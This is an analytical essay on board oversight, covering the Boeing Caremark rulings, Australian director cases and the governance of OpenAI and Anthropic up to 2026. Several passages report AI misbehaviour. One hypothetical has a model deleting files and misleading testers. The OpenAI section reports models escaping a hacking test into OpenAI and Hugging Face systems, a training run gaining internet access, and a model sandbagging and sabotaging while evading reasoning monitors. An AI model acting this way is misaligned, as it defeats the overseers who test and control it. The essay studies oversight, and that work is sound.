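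Shareholders sued Boeing's board again, and the case came back to Zurn. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes their argument that a company which fails, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, applied the usual standard and dismissed the whole case on 13 August.

This time the board had received a lot of information. It discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and Boeing was supposed to tell directors about significant incidents within about a day. Shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to warnings from the board's own papers and argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. Zurn rejected their argument for several reasons.

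| What the board heard | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| Boeing had many inexperienced workers and defective parts from suppliers, and it did a lot of work late or twice | These were ordinary business risks |
| The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had opened formal actions against Boeing | Shareholders did not show that directors knew what the actions were about |
| Workers were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly | Management was working on the problem and had not told the board that it needed to act |
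| Aircraft contained debris, tool controls were weak, and staff who did safety work for the FAA alleged retaliation | Shareholders did not connect these problems to the door plug |

She agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She thought the directors had seen yellow flags at most. Treating thorough reports as proof of disloyalty would punish boards for doing what the oversight duty requires.

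That concern is reasonable, because managers would write fewer warnings if every one in a board pack could later support a lawsuit. The ruling should reassure directors who want more information about AI.

The reasoning about the incorrect certifications is harder to accept. Management told directors in 2022 that it had analysed the causes, introduced training and simplified the instructions. In 2023, it told them that the problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn reasoned that the board had no clear need to step in because management was still working on the problem. But a careful director could have read the 2023 report as evidence that this work was failing. Although Delaware law did not require it, the board could have agreed in 2022 to slow production unless incorrect certifications fell by a set amount within a year.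 It would then have had to make a decision when it received the 2023 report.

The reasoning about the FAA's formal actions also gives directors little incentive to ask questions. The board knew that the regulator had opened the actions, but the shareholders' claim failed partly because they could not show that the board knew what the actions were about.

*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden, 2026) suggests that the Boeing ruling takes a narrower view of liability than some other recent rulings, such as *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 case about Regions Bank. In that case, the judge accepted that a former executive's complaint could be a red flag and that several weaker warnings could add up to one. Regions' directors did respond to the warnings, but they took a year and a half to end the illegal practice. In the judge's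 view, they delayed so that the bank could find a way to replace the lost revenue.

The two cases are fairly easy to reconcile, because Regions' directors allegedly knew the bank was breaking the law and let it continue for money, whereas Boeing's directors knew that the company had trouble following its own procedures and was trying to fix this. Yim and colleagues also mention that the door plug caused only minor injuries. That shouldn't affect whether the directors acted in bad faith, because they would have known the same things if the plug had hit someone.

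For AI, the most important part of the ruling may be that a red flag must resemble the failure that follows. Aircraft parts tend to fail in familiar ways, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways that look unrelated even if they have a common cause. Directors of a frontier developer might read twenty reports of a model deleting files without permission or misleading its testers. If the model later broke into a bank during an internal trial, shareholders would argue that the reports were warnings, and the directors would reply that none of them concerned banks or hacking. A judge would probably see a connection if he or she defined the risk broadly, as "the model ignores instructions", but would not if the definition were as narrow as "the model attacks a bank".

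### Centro, Star and the duty to read

The Australian cases concern carelessness, so the regulator does not have to prove that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Centro directors failed to notice that the accounts misclassified A$2 billion of debt and left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees the group had given after its financial year ended.

Centro's directors had read a good deal about the group's debts and knew, or should have known, how much was due within a year. They could have seen that the accounts showed a different amount. The judge, John Middleton, accepted that the directors were honest and experienced but found that they had all breached their duty, because the law required them personally to read and approve the accounts. The penalties were mild. The chief executive paid A$30,000, the court barred the former finance chief from managing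 companies for two years, and the non-executives received only a declaration that they had broken the law.

*ASIC v Bekier*, decided on 5 March 2026, concerned information about how managers were running the business, which poses a harder problem for part-time directors. ASIC alleged that the casino operator Star Entertainment Group had kept dealing with a company that brought in wealthy gamblers from Asia, despite that company's reported links to organised crime, and had disguised gambling payments on Chinese bank cards as hotel expenses. It sued eleven directors and executives, arguing that the executives had failed to deal with these risks or report them properly to the board, and that the non-executives should have asked more questions about the information they did receive.

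Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. The Federal Court then found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, had also breached their duties. ASIC lost its case against all seven non-executive directors, although some commentary wrongly reports that they were liable. The court dealt with penalties in June.

The case against the non-executives raised the connected questions of what a director must notice in a long board pack and how far the director can rely on executives to point out what matters. The non-executives were in a better position on both questions than Centro's directors, who were approving a short, specific document that conflicted with facts they already had. A passing mention of a gambling promoter, deep in a pack and not flagged by management as important, does not alert a reader in the same way. The result suggests that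 *Healey* requires directors to read and think about their papers, but not to find everything that executives fail to bring to their attention.

*Bekier* is a warning to executives about how they report to the board. If they know a fact is serious, including it somewhere in the board pack may not be enough. For example, a head of claims who mentions a large rise in wrongful refusals in an appendix, under a cheerful summary, should not expect this to pass responsibility to the board.

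AI could weaken directors' defence that information was buried in a long board pack, because a tool can now find every mention of a regulator or criminal investigation within minutes. As Jørgensen suggests, courts may start to judge directors by what such tools could have found. The *Bekier* judge's objection to directors privately relying on AI summaries is also sensible, because the chair cannot know what any director has read if each uses a different tool.

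### Lawsuits about AI

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Predictions about such a claim, including the ones below, therefore rest on cases about ice cream, aircraft and networks.

AI has come up in court in disputes over other duties. In June 2024, pension funds that owned Tesla shares sued Elon Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware, alleging that Musk had started a competing AI company, xAI, and diverted staff and resources to it. The complaint is mainly about a conflict of interest and would be much the same if Musk had started a rival battery company.

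*WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, the Australian case in which two directors followed ChatGPT's advice on removing a third, also offers little guidance on oversight. The directors would have had the same problem if a friend instead of ChatGPT had invented the clause they relied on. The case mainly shows that directors cannot excuse an unlawful act by blaming the tool that suggested it, and that these directors could quickly have checked the company's constitution.

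### One failure under two legal systems

Suppose an insurer's claims software refuses 30,000 claims over two years in breach of insurance law. The insurer repays its customers, pays a fine and loses $400 million in all. Whether its directors are liable depends on what they had heard about the refusals.

In the first version, the board approved the software and never received another report about it. In the second, directors received a quarterly report that put wrongful refusals at 1%. A table on page 430 showed that complaints to the regulator had tripled, but nobody asked about it. In the third, the head of compliance told the board that the software was breaking the law, and the directors left it running for 18 months because fixing it would have lowered profits.

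| What the board heard | Delaware | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after approval | Claim might survive an early dismissal if no system at all covered claims handling | Breach likely if a reasonable director would have asked for reports |
| A reassuring figure, and a warning on page 430 | Claim probably fails | Uncertain for directors; executives who understood the warning are more exposed |
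| A clear warning that the software was illegal | Strong claim of bad faith | Strong claim of breach |

In Delaware, the shareholders' best precedent for the first version is *Marchand*, because handling claims properly is essential to an insurer's business. But Blue Bell, the company in that case, had one product and no board-level system for monitoring its main risk. An insurer would normally have a compliance department that reports to a board committee, and the directors would argue that this covered the software too. AmSouth's directors won with a similar argument in *Stone v. Ritter*. The shareholders would have a stronger case if they could show that the compliance reports left out automated decisions entirely.

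ASIC would find the first version easier to prove, because it would need to show only that a reasonable director of that insurer would have asked how the software was performing. APRA's letter on AI isn't law, but it would make it hard for directors to argue that nobody could have expected them to ask.

The two systems differ most clearly on the second version. In Delaware, the table on page 430 is at most a yellow flag. The directors never noticed it, so they did not consciously ignore it, and even if they were grossly negligent, the company's charter probably protects them from damages. In Australia, ASIC would cite *Healey* to argue that the directors should have read the table. The directors would cite *Bekier* to argue that they relied on the head of claims, whose summary gave them no reason to look. Their case would be weaker if the table were short and clearly labelled, or if a director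 had already heard about the complaints elsewhere.

The head of claims might face a greater risk of liability than the directors. Officers of Australian companies owe a duty of care, and Star's executives lost in court although its non-executive directors won. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers of Delaware companies also owe a duty of oversight, but the board can usually decide whether the company sues them.

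The directors in the third version should be liable under either country's law. This version closely resembles the Regions case, because the directors knew about the illegality and let it continue for the money. The shareholders' main evidence would be the compliance head's memo and the meeting minutes. In Delaware, the directors' insurers might pay if the case settled, whereas an Australian court could also ban the directors from managing companies.

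If the software did nothing illegal, Delaware courts would probably treat the third version as a protected business decision. Australian directors would have more to explain, but they too could argue that they had weighed the risk and accepted it.

### Whether courts reward paperwork

Company lawyers took Boeing's victory as a reason for boards to document their oversight. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to keep records made at the time that show they engaged with the risks in their board papers. Wachtell Lipton (2026) describe a good-faith effort at oversight, "appropriately documented", as a "bulwark" against liability. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), whose firm represented Boeing, make a similar point about detailed records in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*.

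A critic could conclude that Boeing's directors won the second time because they had better records. The company had reorganised its committees, scheduled more reports and recorded concerns, but it still delivered a plane with four bolts missing. The FAA later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, some of them at Boeing's supplier. If a board can read for three years that a problem isn't improving and then use those reports in its defence, companies have more reason to produce reports than to fix the problem.

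The best reply is that bad faith depends on what directors knew, and records are usually the most reliable evidence of that. People's memories change after a disaster, and those facing a lawsuit have a reason to remember being careful. In the Blue Bell trial, Kruse described the company's practices more than ten years after the outbreak, and minutes from 2014 are more trustworthy than anyone's recollection in 2026. Records can also hurt directors, as the memo would in the third version of the insurer's case.

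This is a good defence of using records as evidence, but a record of the information directors received does not show that they used that information. The shareholders' complaint in the second Boeing case contained a little evidence that warnings had led to changes. In April 2022, Boeing planned to build 38 of its 737 MAX planes a month by the end of that year, and in December it moved the date to mid-2023. Zurn treated such delays as a sign that the board was not pursuing production above all else.

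But it is unclear how much of this was the board's work. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, credit the board with agreeing to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. The examples in Zurn's opinion mostly show management postponing its targets and then telling the directors. The directors may have insisted on the delay, or they may have only learned about it from a presentation. The difference hardly mattered in deciding whether they acted in bad faith, but it matters a great deal in judging whether the board made the company safer.

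The criticism is therefore stronger against Delaware's legal standard than against its judges. A test of bad faith identifies directors who don't try to oversee the company, and reports and meetings are decent evidence of trying. It was never designed to distinguish good oversight from mediocre. Australian courts can decide the harder question of whether directors took reasonable care, but they also risk judging a decision by what happened afterwards. The result for Star's non-executive directors suggests that courts can avoid doing so.

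The formal record became still more important in 2025, when Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect internal documents, partly in response to the growing number of oversight claims. Shareholders can now usually demand minutes and board papers but not emails. This will make it harder to sue a board whose emails show indifference if its minutes are careful.

AI will also make company records weaker evidence of oversight. Boeing's staff had to work to produce three years of safety reports, so the reports were at least evidence that someone was paying attention. A model can now write a detailed risk report every week, summarise it for directors and draft minutes that describe a thoughtful discussion. To decide whether anyone was really overseeing the company, judges may have to look for things that are harder to generate, such as a director's handwritten objection, a launch that the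 board delayed, or the board software's log of which pages each director opened.

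## Case study: OpenAI's board from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control. The directors had to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits humanity. The non-executives held no shares, and investors could not vote directors out, which gave the board unusually wide legal freedom to overrule management.

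In November 2023 the directors used that freedom to dismiss the chief executive, but five days later he was set to return. OpenAI has since replaced most of the board and given a committee of directors the power to stop a release. In 2026 the company delayed its most powerful model and twice paused training, but it has disclosed very little about the directors' part in those decisions.

### The dismissal

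The board had six members. Three were executives: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The non-executives were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the non-executives dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after "a deliberative review process", that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

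Much of what the directors knew came from executives who reported to Altman. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the non-executive directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also admitted that he had believed some second-hand accounts without checking them with the people involved.

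In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023, two executives told the directors about their own experiences with Altman and supplied documents.

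Fama and Jensen expected boards to seek junior managers' views of their superiors. OpenAI's directors listened to such views but did much less to test them. They told almost nobody but their lawyers about their plan to remove Altman because, according to Toner, he would have done everything he could to stop them. Brockman did not know what the rest of the board was doing (Fortune, 2024), and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no say.

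### Why legal authority was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. But the directors also needed the cooperation of executives, staff and investors, and they lost most of it within a weekend.

Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly backed Altman and offered both men jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

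The directors lost the support of their allies. Murati, whose screenshots had filled Sutskever's memo, became interim chief executive and then tried to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article, reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back.

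Shear's threat is perhaps the most revealing detail. He had just accepted the job from these directors and had good reason to want their decision to succeed, but they had not given him a case he could defend. Lawyers may have advised the directors against publishing accusations about Altman, but the directors could still have prepared a confidential document for a few people.

OpenAI's value lay mostly in several hundred employees whom a richer company was ready to hire. An insurer that dismisses its chief executive, by contrast, still has its policies, licences and claims department. A board in OpenAI's position can enforce a decision only if enough employees accept it, so it needs to persuade them as part of making the decision.

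### Justified or not

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which both defenders and critics of the old board can cite to support their views.

Defenders of the dismissal argue that it was justified but badly prepared. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement accurately described its reasons. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted on an "abridged timeframe", gave important stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and did not let Altman respond. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the board's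 announcement. Sutskever also testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

The critics think the directors should not have dismissed Altman at all. They can cite WilmerHale's findings that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, called it "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024).

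Neither finding settles the matter. A board can dismiss a chief executive whose conduct does not mandate removal, and few dismissals would meet that standard. The finding on safety can also be reconciled with Toner's account, because a board that depends on its chief executive for information has a safety problem if it cannot find out whether safety processes work. The directors may have decided that they could no longer find this out, even if they did not fear any particular product.

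The critics' better argument is that the directors never heard Altman's side. Some of the accusations were second-hand, and the people making them may have had motives of their own. Without asking him, the directors could not know which accusations he could answer.

The summary also calls for some caution. The full report remains unpublished, and two new directors, Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review and chose the law firm (OpenAI, 2023). Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have stayed out would have been very awkward for them. Still, they published findings that favoured the old board, which suggests that they did not simply write the account they wanted.

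On the public evidence, the dismissal was badly prepared, and nobody outside can say with confidence whether it was right. The directors faced a difficulty: a proper inquiry takes time (WilmerHale's took three months), and Altman would have heard about one within days. But without giving him weeks of warning, they could have written a case that would convince a sceptical outsider, chosen an interim chief executive who had read that case and agreed with it, and telephoned Microsoft with an explanation before making the announcement.

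In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley argued instead that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate. Their experience only partly supports this, because better-prepared directors might have kept control.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 the new board set up a Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee his own safety decisions, an example of the "circular governance" that Sandlin and colleagues warn about.

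Altman left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI, the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in September 2024, and the committee was to receive regular reports on later models. UNB reports that Kolter says the committee can delay or block a release. He would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

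In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Until 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded a research organisation devoted to it. He is probably as well qualified as anyone to ask whether a model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. Kolter and Christiano are the only committee members named in the announcement.

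### The attorneys general's terms

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had spent a year reviewing the plan. They let it proceed on terms that strengthened the committee:

- Decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations, as Fortune (2025) reports. Under Delaware's terms, directors of the company may consider only its mission when they decide such questions, and not shareholders' profits.
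- The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can demand further precautions or halt a release, even if the company's own risk limits would allow the release.
- Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not be directors of the company.

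Unlike the directors of an ordinary Delaware company, OpenAI's directors have agreed under these terms not to consider profit when deciding whether to release a dangerous but lawful model. If they consider it anyway, two public officials who own no shares have grounds to object.

However, there is little separation between the two boards. Taylor chairs both. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he and Kolter meet the minimum of two. If most of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, largely the same people direct the business and oversee it.

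The committee's power is narrower than the one the old board used in 2023, which may make it more useful, because staff and investors are less likely to revolt over a model released six weeks late than over the removal of a founder. But the committee still needs to hear about a danger in time and be willing to annoy a company with billions of dollars at stake in the launch.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

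GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good case for tracing the board's role in a launch. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its rules. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations. The board's committee then "provides oversight of these decisions".

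| Who acts | Role under the framework | What OpenAI's launch summaries disclose about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Measure what the model can do | Detailed results, including a perfect score on a test of building attacks |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | The safeguards, but not the group's recommendation |
| Senior management | Approves or rejects | That "we" judged the safeguards sufficient |
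| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the decision, and can halt the release | Nothing |

Under the framework, the board's committee is involved last, and the launch does not depend on its vote. The committee might have spent days questioning the safety staff or received a short memo afterwards. Neither *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's explanation of the decision, nor its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the board.

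The decision took about four weeks. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). By 1 September it had confirmed the rating and decided that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also gave the model to the US government to review under a voluntary arrangement whose details are secret. Brockman, back as president, declined to tell reporters how the review works, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026).

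The published test results are mostly encouraging. OpenAI built a test in which a model could break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. When testers used tricks to get banned help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59%. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

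However, one result showed that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the software that OpenAI partly relies on to check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI says this happened largely because testers asked for it, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall.

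The model seemed better behaved, but the company had become less able to notice if that was wrong. How much one should offset the other can't be calculated from test scores, so it requires a board's judgment. The directors could reasonably have approved the launch or asked for another month to improve the monitoring. It is not known whether they discussed the question.

The rules were also changing during the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). A committee overseeing Astra would have needed to know who was doing the team's work and which version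 of the rules applied.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, important changes to the rules go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. For EU purposes, though, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, are responsible for overseeing systemic risk. This appears to fit the Code, but those directors may find it hard to challenge research done by another part of the group in California.

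### The two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing an internal hacking test escaped their restrictions. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began treating it as a security incident on 5 July and later called it a "warning shot".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave this incident and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It then resumed smaller work under tighter controls, but did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August.

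The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training gained limited internet access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), gives the timing. Monitoring software detected the access within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added protections.

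In its accounts, OpenAI attributes both pauses to the company, usually as "we". It does not appear to have disclosed who gave the orders, whether the committee approved them, or when directors first heard about either incident. The public knew about the second pause by 27 September, when The Korea Herald reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). Directors presumably knew earlier.

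It would be unfair to expect the directors to have ordered the shutdown themselves, because no board can meet within two and a half hours of an alert, and waiting for a meeting would have been dangerous. The Australian regulators advise boards to decide beforehand who may shut a system down, and that advice fits this case well. OpenAI now has a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Its directors should know who can give that order and whether that person would face consequences if it proved to be a mistake.

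Restarting is different, because there is time to think. OpenAI spent weeks on its new requirements before restarting the large run, and it resumed after the second pause only after adding two independent layers of protection. Both times, a committee could have reviewed the evidence and asked what would make the company stop again.

The next incident came 23 days after the large run restarted. Any director who had approved the restart should then have asked whether staff had failed to meet the new requirements or whether the requirements were incomplete. The timing does not prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since the incident may have involved a different run, and monitoring caught it quickly.

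The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delays for safety, but much weaker evidence about its board. Management might have stopped training because the committee insisted, because it expected the committee to insist, or because Altman and his colleagues were alarmed and would have stopped under any board.

### Staged reviews, safety cases and outside assessors

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the system that resulted from these events. A model passes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by staff for ordinary work, and release to the public. Before it moves to the next stage, it needs a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

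The staff stage is a useful addition because a model can do serious harm before any customer sees it. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk, since the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. A committee that reviews only launches, which boards tend to treat as the main decision, would miss this earlier one.

The division of power looks much the same as before. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident. If people disagree, the advisory group decides. OpenAI's leaders can therefore decide what the public learns about their mistakes, although the committee could presumably overrule them.

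OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, a practice from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training of this kind continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the company does not yet think it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

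Safety cases could help directors more than a long list of test results. A safety case must state a claim, such as "this model cannot leave its test environment", and set out the evidence for it. A director who can't run the tests can still follow the argument and ask which piece of evidence, if wrong, would undermine the claim. But management writes the case, and a fluent argument for safety can be more misleading than a messy set of results, so the committee would want someone outside management to challenge it.

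OpenAI's embedded assessors might do that. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four outside organisations whose staff will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They may publish their findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic had already announced a similar arrangement.

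In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

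The restrictions matter for the board as well as the public. In 2023 the directors learned about their chief executive from employees who approached them privately. An assessor who can talk only to approved employees is much less likely to hear such accounts. The committee could partly make up for this by meeting the assessors without management present, as boards do with internal auditors, but it is not known whether it does.

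### The decisions scored

The table scores three decisions against the six parts of structured judgment. For 2026, "management" means that the company did something of the kind, but the directors' role is unknown.

| | Dismissal, 2023 | Release of Astra, 2026 | Pauses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined question | Partly: whether to trust Altman, but not how the company would run without him | Management: whether safeguards reduced the risk enough | Management: whether training could safely continue |
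| Criteria set in advance | Not known | Management: published limits, under revision at the time | For stopping, not known; for restarting, management wrote new ones during the August pause |
| Separate assessments | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Organised challenge | No: Altman could not reply, and there was no full inquiry | Management: hostile testing inside and outside the company; among directors, not known | Not known |
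| Recorded reasons | A short public statement and Sutskever's memo; minutes not public | Management: detailed; the committee's reasons not known | Management: detailed; the committee's reasons not known |
| Trigger for review | Not known | Required by OpenAI's rules; not known what it was for Astra | Not known |

The 2023 column has the worst scores, although it covers the only one of the three decisions that directors certainly made themselves. The Astra column has better scores largely because OpenAI's technical staff follow written rules. The board doesn't deserve credit for that, and the better scores don't show that the 2026 directors judged better than the 2023 ones.

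Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI must record why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. It must also consider every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. This comes close to structured judgment. A committee that had read those conditions before Astra's launch could check them later without redoing the whole assessment.

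More is known about the 2023 decision only because its collapse led to an inquiry, interviews with a former director and sworn testimony. Nothing similar has made the committee's work in 2026 public. OpenAI could fill many of the gaps without helping competitors or hackers. For each major release and each restart of training, it could publish the date the committee received the evidence, whether the committee met before or after management decided, and whether it asked for changes.

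## Case study: Anthropic's board and trust, with other developers compared

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets a group of people with no financial interest in the company choose most of its directors. This group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can affect a model's release only through the directors it elects, because it does not run the company or approve its models. Its value therefore depends on what those directors learn and whether they would overrule the founders.

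### The trust's share and the founders' share

Ordinarily, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that these powers lead directors to put shareholders first, which matters most when a company can badly harm people who have no dealings with it. It therefore created a special share that let the trustees elect some of the directors.

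The trustees were to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its majority, but a company owned by the seven founders will gain a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how each class of share works.

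| Who holds the shares | Say over directors | Say over other shareholder votes | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority | Generally none | No end date |
| The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on the rest | 50.1% | When fewer than three founders have belonged to it for 90 days |
| Public shareholders, and founders through their ordinary shares | At most 49.9% of the vote on the rest | At most 49.9% | No end date |
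| Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | Limited matters only | Not stated |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None, unless the law requires it | Shares gain votes if sold to an unrelated buyer |

The founders keep their 50.1% even if they give away almost all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. A disagreement among the founders would therefore give power to investors, not the trust. As long as the founders agree, public shareholders who are angry about a safety failure cannot vote out any director.

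Two of the founders also sit on the board. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chair, so an executive chairs the board that supervises management. Anthropic will count as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors.

A vacancy can also deprive the trust of its majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted the board's seats in early October, before the filing. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its choices had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

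If the board had split evenly on whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. They may have been looking for the right person, or may not have expected a close vote. But a body whose main power is to appoint directors should not take five months to fill the seat that would give its appointees a majority.

### How the arrangement can change

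In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to amend. It expected most changes to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But "failsafe" provisions let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The majority needed would rise as the trust gained power.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strong this protection is. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contains no way for other shareholders to override the trust, so loops infers that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint was not public then either.

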